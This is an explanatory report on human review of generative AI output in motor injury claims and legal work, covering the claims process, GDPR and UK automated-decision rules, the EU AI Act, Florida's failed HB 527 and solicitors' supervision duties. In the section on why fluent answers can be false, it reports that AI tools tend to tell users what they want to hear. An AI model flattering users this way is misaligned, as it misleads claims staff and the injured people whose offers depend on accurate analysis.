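# When a person must review generative AI output in legal and claims work

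## Where generative AI enters legal and claims work, and what human review means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material in reply to instructions. The form that matters most in legal and claims work is the large language model ("the model" for short), which is trained on text and produces text in reply to instructions and documents. Law firms, insurers and the companies that handle claims for them use these models to value injuries, draft letters and court documents, and extract facts from files. Human review means that a person examines the model's output, and can change or stop it, before anyone relies on it. Reviewing everything uses up much of the time the model saved, but a firm that reviews nothing will eventually send out something false. Most firms will review only some outputs, so they need a way to decide which ones a person must check.

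Insurers and law firms use AI tools, but it is harder to establish how widely. In Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026), Jessica Gross and Brett Carey cite surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators. The surveys found that insurers widely use AI and machine learning to estimate and sort home and motor claims and to collect data. Gross and Carey give no percentages, and "machine learning" includes older statistical tools, so the finding doesn't show how many insurers use language models. For Britain, Simon Murray of the law firm DWF thinks it almost certain that most claims processes now use AI somewhere, though this is a practitioner's judgement (*The evolving role of AI in the insurance claims process*). Among law firms, Macfarlanes' *Human-in-the-loop* describes AI tools as long embedded in contract drafting and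 due diligence, but also gives no figures.

### The parties, and who instructs whom

The injured person, called the claimant, claims against the driver at fault, but that driver's insurer investigates, negotiates and pays. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *RTA Small Claims Protocol* sets the rules for road accident claims of up to £5,000 for the injury and £10,000 overall. In the protocol, "compensator" means the paying side, including a representative who handles the claim for the insurer. An admission from a hired claims company therefore counts as the compensator's admission.

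Such a claims-handling company, or third-party administrator, works under contract to the insurer. Its claims handlers (adjusters, in the United States) investigate, value and settle claims. The arrangement is common. *Home and travel claims handling arrangements* (2025), a review by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covered 23 home and travel insurers, all of which outsourced some claims work. The outsourced work ranged from only the customer's first call to the whole operation. The review did not cover motor insurers. According to Deloitte's *GI claims handling*, more than 90% of the managing general agents (firms that run insurance business on an insurer's behalf) in the Association of British Insurers outsource their claims management.

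A loss adjuster is a specialist whom the insurer instructs to investigate a loss and estimate its cost. According to Insurance Post's *Selecting the right TPA partner*, a large insurer will almost certainly have its own claims staff and back them with an outside network of adjusters and repairers. One law firm takes instructions from the claimant and another from the insurer or its claims company. Some insurers reach an investigator through a claims administrator or a solicitor, and the FCA's *Outsourcing claim activities to private investigators* still treats this as outsourcing by the insurer. The software supplier licenses the model to any of these firms and usually has no dealings with the claimant.

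Suppose a claims-handling company takes on 2,000 motor injury claims a month for several insurers. For each claim, its model drafts a valuation, a letter and a data extract, which makes 6,000 outputs a month, or nearly 300 every working day. Such a company would be large but plausible. Legal Futures' *Motor injury claims and OIC activity fall to new low* reports 282,428 new UK motor injury claims in 2025, so the company would handle about one in twelve.

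### One claim from notification to settlement

A driver who suffers whiplash and two injured knees in a collision can start her claim through an online portal, following the steps in Official Injury Claim's *Guide to Making a Claim* (2026). She or her solicitor enters an account of the accident and the injuries, and she signs a statement of truth. A model may have drafted the account. Even if it added a detail that never happened, she has signed the statement, and anyone who signs without an honest belief in the facts risks proceedings for contempt of court. At the insurer, a model turns the form into a data extract of names, dates, registration numbers and injuries. The claims handler works from that extract and may never check the form.

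The insurer then has 30 business days to respond on liability, meaning who caused the accident. It can admit liability in full, admit a percentage, deny it, or accept fault but dispute that the accident injured anyone. A model can compare the drivers' accounts, propose one of these responses and draft the defendant's version of events. The claimant relies on the response as soon as it appears on the portal. Under the Ministry of Justice's protocol, an admission binds the insurer, which can later withdraw only the concession that the accident caused some injury, and only in certain circumstances. An insurer that has admitted 50% of the blame can later propose a higher share but not a lower one.

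Official Injury Claim's *Claims data* (2026) records 36,409 liability decisions between April and June 2026. Insurers admitted full liability in 77% of them, and full or partial liability in 79%. A model that always proposed full admission would therefore have matched about 77% of the insurers' decisions without using any facts from the file.

Next, the claimant obtains a medical report, and no one can settle the whiplash part of the claim until the insurer has seen it. The claimant checks the report first. She has one chance to challenge factual errors, but no right to have the expert's opinion changed, including the opinion on how long recovery will take. Her solicitor might use a model to look for mistakes in the report, and the claims handler might use one to summarise it and find the recovery period, on which much of the compensation depends.

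Meanwhile, the insurer sets a reserve, the sum it puts aside to cover the claim's expected cost. A model can propose that figure from the injuries and past claims. The claimant never sees the reserve, but the insurer's finance staff rely on it, and the handler who later values the offer may too. Portal claims that settled between April and June 2026 took an average of 367 days, so an inaccurate reserve can stay in the accounts for a year.

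Once the claimant has sent her evidence, the insurer has 20 business days to make an offer. *Rabot v Hassam*, which reached the Court of Appeal, shows how injuries like hers are valued. The legal tariff set £1,390 for the whiplash. The knee injuries, which no tariff covers, were valued at £2,500. Deducting £790 for the overlap between the two left £3,100. The whiplash figure comes from a table, but the knee valuation and the deduction require judgement. Most claims need that judgement, because 69.5% of those in Official Injury Claim's breakdown mix tariff and non-tariff injuries, and only 26.5% fall under the tariff alone.

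Deductions then follow in a set order, starting with the claimant's share of the blame, then any reduction for not wearing a seatbelt, and finally state benefits and interim payments. In the guide's sample calculation, these deductions reduce a £4,000 valuation to a payment of £2,112.50. If a model subtracted the fixed sums before applying the percentages, its working would look just as orderly, but the payment would come to £2,325.

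A model is an obvious tool for drafting the letters and portal messages that set out an offer and the reasons for it, but a small mistake in one can be expensive. An insurer that accepts fault but disputes the injury loses that argument if its offer includes any sum for the injury, even a modest goodwill payment that the draft put in the wrong box. If the claimant accepts an offer, the claim closes for good and the insurer must normally pay within ten business days. If the two sides cannot agree, the claimant can go to court. The portal fills in much of the court form from data it already holds, so an early mistake can reach the judge. Lawyers on either side may also use a model to draft documents and arguments, on which the court and the opponent then rely. Many claims above the portal's limits follow a separate route with its own stages, under the Ministry of Justice's *Pre-Action Protocol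 for Low Value Personal Injury Claims in Road Traffic Accidents*.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the instructions, the documents supplied and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model learns to make this calculation by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, and then usually from examples and ratings of good answers. This training favours text that resembles a good answer. True statements are often more likely to be chosen, because they are common in the training text or appear in the file, but the process does not compare the finished sentence with the medical report unless someone has built a separate check.

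An AI-generated summary can read equally well whether it says "recovery within nine months" or "recovery within ten months". In *Briggs v Laditan*, which the Court of Appeal considered alongside *Rabot*, nine months of whiplash was worth £840 under the tariff, while in *Rabot* eight to ten months was worth £1,390. An error of one month in a summary could therefore change the offer by £550.

Output with no factual basis, such as an invented case or medical finding, is a fabrication, which many writers call a hallucination. Many other errors are more ordinary, such as leaving out a second injury or repeating an outdated source. For example, Official Injury Claim's own guide still gives 2024 as the earliest date for the next review of the whiplash tariff, although 2025 regulations have since amended the tariff. A faithful summary of the guide would repeat the outdated line. The wording of a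 request also affects the output. An article on Mondaq, based on a webinar by the US law firm Wilson Elser, warns that AI tools tend to tell users what they want to hear, and advises claims staff to ask open questions that don't hint at the answer they expect.

The same article identifies undue trust, rather than unreliable software, as the central risk. That is only partly right, because trust is misplaced only when the software makes an error. But an error does little harm unless someone acts on it, so the timing of review matters a great deal.

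### The moment of reliance and the review point

The moment of reliance is the point at which an output first affects someone, such as when a letter goes out, an offer appears on the portal, a payment leaves the account, or a party files a document. The firm can correct an error in a few minutes before then, but may be unable to correct it afterwards. For example, a claimant can accept a mistaken offer the same afternoon and close the claim. Even if she does not reply, the insurer must wait ten business days before it can withdraw the offer.

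Finding this moment takes care. A data extract with the wrong recovery period affects nobody while it sits in the claims system. But the valuation is based on the extract and the letter is based on the valuation, so the claimant relies on all three when the offer arrives. A reviewer who checks only the letter will find that its figures match the valuation and pass it. The moment can also arrive without any document. If the insurer does not respond on liability in time, the protocol treats it as having admitted liability in full. A model that sorts incoming claims could therefore cause that admission by putting a claim in the wrong queue.

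A review point is a fixed place in the process where output stops until a named person has examined it and decided whether it can proceed. Macfarlanes recommends a similar approach, with clear checkpoints in the workflow where a person must step in, and compares the model to a junior colleague whose drafts a senior lawyer reviews. The comparison is a good guide to who is responsible, but it works less well for volume because no junior colleague produces 6,000 drafts a month. Law firms' supervision habits assume that the senior person has time to read the drafts.

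### Five arrangements for review

A firm can arrange review in five ways. The table applies each to the invented firm's 2,000 monthly valuations. It assumes a 5% control sample, a selection rule that sends every valuation the tariff alone does not settle to a person, and the same mix of injuries as on the portal.

| Arrangement | Model valuations a person examines | Model valuations that go out unexamined |
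|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 2,000 |
| Control sample | 100 | 1,900 |
| Review of selected outputs | 1,470 | 530 |
| Review of every output | 2,000 | 0 |
| Decision made without the model | None to examine | 0 |

If no one reviews the model's valuation, it becomes the offer. The law may not allow this for a given decision, even if the software can do it.

A control sample is a random selection of outputs to check, including those that would otherwise go unreviewed. It mainly shows how often the model is wrong. It protects few claimants directly, and none if the firm checks the sample after the offers have gone out. Insurers already know the method from supervising contractors. The FCA lists claims sample testing among the good practices it found, along with regular quality checks and audits.

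In review of selected outputs, the firm chooses which outputs a person checks. It can use a fixed rule, as in the table, or routing by confidence, which sends a person the outputs whose scores suggest they are more likely to be wrong. The rule in the table sends nearly three-quarters of the valuations to a person because mixed injuries are so common. A rule that sent fewer would save more time, but more claimants would depend on a figure nobody had checked.

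Reviewing every output guarantees that a person has a chance to catch errors before each offer, but the reviewer may still miss them. At ten minutes each, reviewing the firm's 6,000 monthly outputs would take 1,000 hours.

When a claims handler decides without the model, they read the medical report and set the value before seeing the model's figure. They have no draft that they could approve too easily. The firm gives up the model's speed on that decision, but it can still run the model afterwards and compare the two results.

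The firm can use different arrangements for different tasks. On a single claim, it might have a handler decide liability unaided and review the valuation because of the knees, but send a routine acknowledgement letter without anyone reading it, while taking a control sample from all three kinds of output.

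## Claims decisions and personal data: where the law requires a person

A firm cannot choose freely among those five arrangements for every task, because some laws require a person to take part in a decision before it reaches the claimant, however rarely the model is wrong. To build these reviews into its process, the firm has to know whom each rule binds, which decision triggers it, what the person must do, and whether the rule is in force. The last point needs checking at the end of 2026, because the UK regulator has published its guidance as a draft, the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI, and a detailed Florida bill on property and motor claims died in committee.

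### The EU's ban on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. In a claim that is normally the insurer, though it can also be a claims company or a law firm. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by legislation, or made with her explicit consent. A solely automated decision that uses health data is allowed only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. The controller must still protect her when an exception applies, and the law firm Mills & Reeve points out in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026)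 that two of the three exceptions expressly require a chance to contest the decision with a human being.

A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU makes it harder for an insurer to argue that its claims handler always makes the final decision. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had given a bank a score predicting how likely a loan applicant was to repay. The bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how the agency had calculated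 the score.

The ruling concerned loans, so applying it to claim valuations is an inference. The inference seems fairly strong, because a handler who pays whatever figure a supplier's model proposes is in much the same position as the bank. An insurer in the EU should therefore know how often its handlers depart from the model's figure. The ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, but they may still take it into account.

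Regulators enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, partly for failing to give drivers enough information. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The case covered events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The fraud suspensions are especially relevant to insurers because a claims system that freezes a payment when a model flags the claim as suspicious works in a similar way.

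### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

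Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as describing a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". That is accurate for ordinary personal data. A firm can take a significant decision without human involvement if it has a lawful basis and provides four safeguards. It must give the person affected information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties also cover decisions that someone else takes on the controller's behalf, so an insurer that hires a claims company is still bound by them.

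For injury claims the change is much smaller. Article 22B keeps the prohibition for any significant decision based "entirely or partly" on special category data, which includes health data. An injury valuation is based on a medical report, so the firm may automate it only under one of two conditions, both of which are awkward for a motor claim.

One condition is explicit consent, and the decision must rest entirely on data to which the claimant has consented. A claims file also holds other people's statements about her, such as the other driver's account of the accident. Her consent to the use of her medical report would not cover them.

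The other condition requires a substantial public interest, and the decision must also be either necessary for a contract between the claimant and a controller or required or authorised by law. An insurance provision in the Data Protection Act 2018 may help meet the public interest requirement. The contract requirement is harder to meet because the injured driver has no policy with the other driver's insurer. The insurer could argue that a settlement is itself a contract, but claims handlers have settled such claims by hand for decades, which makes it harder to argue that automation is necessary to enter into one. Data protection law also lets insurers use health data to defend legal claims, but that permission covers using the report, not deciding the claim without a person.

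So the firm should treat a person's involvement in valuing an injury as compulsory. Liability is less clear-cut, because it depends mainly on who hit whom. But the full claim form also describes the injuries, and a decision based even partly on them falls under the stricter rule. To automate liability decisions, the firm would have to keep medical details out of the model's input. It could hardly do that for the response that accepts fault but disputes that the accident injured anyone.

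The UK rule also covers decisions in the claimant's favour. The parallel rule for the police, in the same section of the Act, limits significant decisions to those with an "adverse" effect, but the rule for businesses omits that word. A firm that reviews every refusal but sends acceptances automatically has therefore not met the whole duty, particularly when an acceptance comes with an offer that would close the claim for too little.

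### What counts as meaningful involvement

The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. It requires firms to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour), and it lets the government add detail by regulation. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the fullest account of the term.

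Under the ICO's draft test, the person should review the decision while the review can still change the outcome. They need the ability to influence the decision, the authority to alter it, and enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. They should also consider the data and factors behind the decision. A claims handler who checks only that the letter matches the model's valuation would fail this last criterion, because the relevant data are in the medical report.

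The ICO wants the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. This rules out two of the five arrangements for injury valuations, at least as the earlier table applied them. The control sample would leave 1,900 offers a month that no person had considered. The selection rule would leave 530, which are the valuations that the tariff alone settles.

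The firm could argue that the system makes no decision in those 530, because the ICO does not treat applying a simple rule that a human has already set as a decision by the system. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and lets software apply the choice. Looking up ten months of whiplash in a statutory table is similar. But someone or something must first work out that the figure is ten months, and a model that does this from a medical report is analysing personal data about the claimant. The firm could have a handler read the prognosis and settle the recovery period, then let software look up the sum. The handler would have to exercise judgement, because the ICO also warns that the rules still apply when a person merely enters data for a system to decide on. Fully reviewing the 530 at ten minutes each would add about 88 hours a month, and confirming only the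 recovery period should take less time.

A person must review the decision before the firm applies it to the claimant, while the reviewer can still change it. A handler who examines offers the following week may find errors, but this does not make the original decisions human ones. The fact that people designed the system does not make them human decisions either. The ICO advises keeping a record of how the person was involved, so the firm should log what the handler examined and decided, as well as their name.

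The model can still do much of the work. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. A claims handler who reads the file, uses the model's figure as one input and sets the offer does much the same.

The ICO does not say directly whether a motor injury offer is a significant decision. It lists financial circumstances among the factors to consider, including the "evaluation, provision or denial of insurance or benefits". Another draft page, *What is ADM*, treats a premium based on a risk score as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved. Neither example is a third party's injury claim, but an offer that can settle someone's legal right to compensation is hard to describe as insignificant. If a firm cannot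 reliably tell which people a decision significantly affects, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone.

The statute binds firms now, but the ICO published this guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026). In *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO undertakes to withdraw the previous guidance once the new text is final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due in summer 2026, so a firm should check for it before fixing its procedures. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code of practice, which is not expected to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

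The wording may change, but a firm would be unwise to wait for the final version. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A process that gives handlers real authority over every injury offer should still comply under most plausible revisions, while one that relies on sampling probably would not.

### Why the EU AI Act mostly misses claim valuation

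The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and sets its heaviest duties for those it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, guard against over-relying on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

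Article 14 requires that human oversight be possible, but it does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Most claims tools fall outside these duties. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but does not name motor or property insurance, or the valuation of claims. According to the Act's recitals, a badly designed system could shut people out of life and health insurance or discriminate against them, with serious consequences for their health and livelihood. That concern is about getting insured at an acceptable price, while an insurer values a claim after the loss. The distinction is not entirely satisfying, because a wrongly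 refused health claim can do as much damage as an unaffordable premium. An insurer should also check what else its tool does. If a health insurer's claims model also scores customers for their next premium, that second use is on the list.

The duties do not yet apply, even for listed uses. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to claims decisions in the EU in the meantime, so an insurer whose valuation tool is not listed in Annex III also has to consider Article 22.

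### American insurance rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and the states regulate insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) writes model rules that bind insurers only when a state adopts them. Under its 2023 model bulletin on AI, which more than twenty states have adopted, insurers should have a written programme for governing and testing their AI systems, including those they buy from suppliers. The controls should match the risk to consumers, which insurers judge partly by how far people are involved in the final decision. An insurer must therefore consider human involvement and be able to explain it to its regulator, but the bulletin does not require a person to be involved in any particular claim.

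The older rules on unfair claims practices have more bearing on individual decisions. McGuireWoods, a law firm writing for policyholders, notes that most states have adopted a version of the NAIC's model act, which makes it an unfair practice to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation based on all available information. The firm argues that an insurer unable to explain a model's refusal may struggle to prove that it investigated properly. Its lawyers act against insurers, but their reasoning is sound. It does not show that a person must investigate, because the rule doesn't specify who or what carries out the investigation.

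The model act also covers conduct frequent enough to suggest a general business practice. An AI model that misses the same kind of evidence in every file could reach that threshold within a month, whereas one careless handler may never reach it.

Several states, including California and Arizona, go further, but only for health cover. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans and health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision. Arizona's HB 2175 has applied to health plans since July 2026. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, it requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually before the plan issues it, using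 independent medical judgement and not relying solely on a recommendation from another source. Knight's article comes from a company that sells software to health plans, so a plan should check this summary against the statute. Neither law applies to an ordinary dispute over whiplash or a damaged roof.

### Florida's HB 527

Florida's legislature came close to covering such disputes with HB 527, which would have applied to workers' compensation carriers, health maintenance organisations (a type of health plan) and most other insurers, including motor and home insurers. The bill is not law, but it shows how a legislature might turn the idea of human review into specific steps.

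The version of the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) that the House passed would have let AI help process a claim and recommend approving, reducing or denying it. But only a "qualified human professional" could have decided to deny any part of a claim or reduce a payment. That person would have needed authority under Florida's insurance code to adjust or deny claims, and the ability to use it on the claim in question, so a junior employee who could only press "approve" would not have qualified.

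Where AI had assisted, this person had to analyse the facts and the policy terms independently of the AI, review the accuracy of its output, and determine that the claim was not payable or that the payment should be lower, all before the denial or reduction. The independent analysis is the demanding part. A handler who read only the model's summary of the file would not have met this requirement, however carefully they checked the summary for consistency. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should take the relevant data into account but is not expressly required to do a separate analysis.

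The insurer then had to record the professional's name, title, business address and unique identifier, the date and time of the decision, and the basis for it, including any information from the AI. A denial letter had to give contact details and the identifier in place of the name, and state that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. Insurers using AI also had to describe in their claims manuals how they used it and how they complied. Regulators could inspect all of this. The staff analysis in the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026) put fines for workers' compensation carriers at up to $2,500 for an unintentional violation and $20,000 for a wilful one, with caps of $10,000 and $100,000 for violations arising from the same action.

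The bill left gaps that would have mattered for motor injury claims. It did not define "reduce". If an injured driver asks for $30,000 and the insurer first offers $18,000, it is unclear whether the insurer has reduced a payment or only valued the claim. For insurers other than workers' compensation carriers and health plans, the bill also required the special wording only in letters to "an insured", so an injured person claiming against another driver's policy might never have received it.

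Representative Hillary Cassel sponsored the bill, and Senator Bradley sponsored a companion, SB 202. Judging by the terms of their approach, the case for it is accountability, because a customer who is refused can trace the decision to someone who has read the file and had the power to decide otherwise. The staff analysis also shows why legislators might act now. Of 193 motor insurers that the NAIC surveyed, 88% used AI or machine learning or planned to, as did 70% of 194 home insurers. Because those figures include insurers that only had plans, they are a better measure of interest than of automated refusals.

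Associated Industries of Florida (AIF), a business lobby, opposed the bill. AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) argued that more documentation, disclosure and manual review would remove much of AI's efficiency, slow claims down and raise costs for businesses. The brief gives no estimate, and the legislature's staff called the financial effect indeterminate. Legislators had already softened the bill. A House subcommittee clarified that a person need review only denials, partial denials and reductions, so insurers could still have paid straightforward claims automatically. The final text also dropped a reference to "algorithms", which the previous version had defined broadly enough to include an ordinary payment formula.

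The invented firm's 2,000 monthly claims give a rough idea of the burden. On the English portal, 23% of liability decisions fell short of a full admission. At that rate, the firm would make 460 such decisions a month, and analysing them independently would take about 77 hours at ten minutes each. If every offer below the claimant's demand counted as a reduction, the firm could have to analyse nearly all 2,000 claims. The lobby's objection is therefore much stronger if "reduce" is read broadly.

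The House passed the bill by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026. It died in the Senate's Rules Committee on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), which records no committee vote. The companion bill died the same day. A similar proposal, the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 794* (2025), had failed the year before. House staff noted in February 2026 that Florida's insurance code did not regulate insurers' use of AI. That leaves motor claims under the state's general rule against denying claims without a reasonable investigation.

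### Review points the firm cannot remove

The table assumes that the invented firm does the same work, including personal injury claims, in England and Florida. It shows what these rules require a person to do for each decision, with the failed Florida bill for comparison. The English column follows the ICO's draft test and assumes that offers and liability decisions are significant. Solicitors and attorneys who handle these claims also have professional duties.

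| Decision | England, in force | Florida, in force | Florida, if HB 527 had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer based on a medical report | A handler with authority to change the figure considers the report and decides before the offer goes out | No specific human act; reasonable investigation before any denial | Independent analysis, accuracy check and recorded decision, if the offer counts as a reduction |
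| Liability denied or blame shared | The same involvement if health data played any part; otherwise a person must intervene if the claimant asks | No specific human act; reasonable investigation before any denial | Independent analysis, accuracy check and recorded decision |
| Liability admitted in full | The same rule as for a denial | None | None |
| Payment frozen on suspicion of fraud | If the effect is significant, the same rule as for a denial | No specific human act | None until the insurer denies or reduces the claim |
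| Reserve | None, unless it determines the offer | None | None |
| Data extract | None for the extract alone, but whoever decides the claim must consider the relevant data behind it | None | Accuracy check before a denial or reduction that used it |
| Routine acknowledgement letter | None | None | None |

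## Lawyers' work: what regulators and courts require a person to check

A solicitor acting in one of these claims has professional duties that the table leaves out. How much of a decision a machine took matters under data protection law, but not under the professional rules for lawyers. Those rules require the lawyer's work to meet the same standard, whoever or whatever produced the draft. If a defence wrongly states that the injured driver admitted fault, it misleads the court whether a paralegal or a model wrote the sentence.

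The rules work this way because a judge or client can rarely see how a document came about and has to trust the person who put their name to it. A regulator can also discipline that person, but not software. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales. Its *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice dated 17 August, states that AI has no separate legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it.

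A lawyer cannot blame the model for a mistake, but an output does not need review merely because a model wrote it. A case citation needs the same check whether a model or a trainee supplied it. A research note that the lawyer throws away needs no check.

The SRA's rules cover law firms and individual solicitors, including those who work in-house for an insurer or a claims company. They do not cover ordinary claims handlers at companies the SRA does not regulate, so they do not cover most of the invented firm's staff. The rules can still apply when a solicitor later uses the firm's outputs. If the insurer's solicitor copies the accident date from the firm's data extract into a defence, she is responsible for that date.

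### The SRA's warning notice

The notice raises concerns about false information, including fabricated cases, in court papers and other documents, and about lawyers putting clients' confidential information into AI tools without adequate safeguards. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and a number of investigations continue. The SRA has received reports from senior judges and from solicitors who reported themselves. The figure of 42 counts reports rather than proven breaches and excludes errors that nobody noticed, so it is a poor measure of how common the problem is.

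The SRA sets standards and leaves firms to decide how to meet them, so the notice prescribes no review procedure. It is most specific about legal authorities. A solicitor should be sure that every case named in a submission is genuine and relevant, has a citation that others can verify, and advances the argument. The notice also repeats the High Court's reminder in *Ayinde*, a 2025 case involving fabricated citations, that lawyers must verify all the content of their legal submissions, which a firm could not do by checking a sample.

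The notice is less strict about other work. It relies on existing duties to provide a competent service, supervise staff effectively and maintain systems that control the risks of AI, and recommends an approach proportionate to the risk. A supervisor who fails to review a junior colleague's work adequately may also be in breach if false citations reach the court. Solicitors who disregard the notice risk disciplinary action.

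The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, told them in May to treat agentic AI as high risk, Taddia (2026) reports in *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns*. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps on their own, so they could send or file a document before anyone has read it.

### Delegating litigation after *Mazur*

Lawyers have long delegated drafting, so the rules on supervising staff are an obvious guide to how much of a model's work they should check. In England and Wales, it is a crime for anyone other than an authorised or exempt person to "carry on the conduct of litigation", which covers formal steps such as issuing a claim. In 2025 a High Court judge decided that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The decision caused problems for many firms, whose clerks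 routinely started simple debt and injury claims.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 31 March 2026 in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*. It interpreted "conduct of litigation" as the tasks involved in litigation, and "carry on" as directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. An unauthorised person can therefore perform any of the tasks on behalf of a solicitor who keeps that responsibility.

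The court held that the statute did not require as much prior approval as the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, had argued for. The Law Society had said that a solicitor must approve the documents in every case before staff start proceedings, though it later accepted an exception for certain simple claims under rigorous controls. Some work will need approval in advance, but for routine work, regular meetings and sampling the staff's work may be enough. The court left the details to the regulators.

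The Law Society then published guidance suggesting that inadequate supervision could itself amount to the crime. Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application* reports that the court disagreed and slightly amended the judgment in April to remove the ambiguity. Poor supervision is a matter for the regulator. However, some firms that manage claims for injured people rely on an exemption from FCA authorisation that applies only if a legal practitioner in the same organisation directs and supervises the work. The SRA's *Effective supervision* warns that a firm without that authorisation commits an offence if it fails to meet this condition.

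Much of the work on a motor claim falls outside the conduct of litigation, which was the issue in *Mazur*. Under the SRA's guidance, work before proceedings, letters to the opponent, gathering evidence and instructing experts are unlikely to count as conducting litigation. An offer on the portal therefore doesn't count, but a solicitor who makes one must still provide a competent service.

Under the expanded guidance that the SRA (2026) published on 12 June, the level of supervision depends on the harm that defective work could do, the judgement the task needs and the experience of the person doing it. For high-risk work, the supervisor might need some awareness of every file. For standardised, low-risk work, a small sample may be reasonable if it includes work the supervisee did not ask the supervisor to look at. In one of the guidance's fictional case studies, a firm with a large volume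 of high-risk work checks only a small sample because reading every file is unrealistic. The SRA would not accept this, and would expect the firm to pay for more supervision.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority's rewritten supervision guidance has only two short paragraphs on AI. The whole document is 24 pages long, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. In the two paragraphs, the regulator asks firms to ensure "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" of AI outputs, and to keep an authorised individual ultimately responsible. The paragraphs do not specify how much review is appropriate.

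### How far a model resembles an unqualified assistant

The SRA deals with AI separately from unqualified staff, so applying the staff rules to a model is an inference. Under the rules that transfer easily, the solicitor keeps responsibility, defines which tasks she has delegated and adjusts her checks to the risk. The advice to sample work that the supervisee did not raise with her transfers particularly well, because it describes a control sample.

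The SRA's signs of lost control include an unauthorised person making substantive decisions about the proceedings or determining strategy. If a solicitor adopts a line of defence generated by a model and signs the document without considering any other, she is no longer really directing the case.

Other parts of the guidance depend on the supervisee being a person, such as the statement that supervision should always include some direct discussion. A solicitor can ask a paralegal why her summary gives nine months for recovery, and the paralegal may remember which page she read. A model will also produce an answer, but it generates the explanation in the same way as the summary. Even a plausible answer is therefore weak evidence of where the figure came from, so the solicitor has to check the medical report.

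The guidance also expects staff to refer unusual problems to their supervisor. A worried paralegal can do this without a special procedure, and she could lose her job for hiding a mistake. A model will refer a problem only if someone has built a way for it to do so, and the firm should test whether that mechanism works. A firm can't discipline a model as it would a paralegal, but it can withdraw the model or correct its instructions. One correction can improve the drafts on every later file, which is an advantage over retraining a team of paralegals. But a supplier's update can change the model's behaviour overnight. The guidance allows less checking of someone with a long record of good work, whereas a model's record is good evidence only for the version and task the firm tested.

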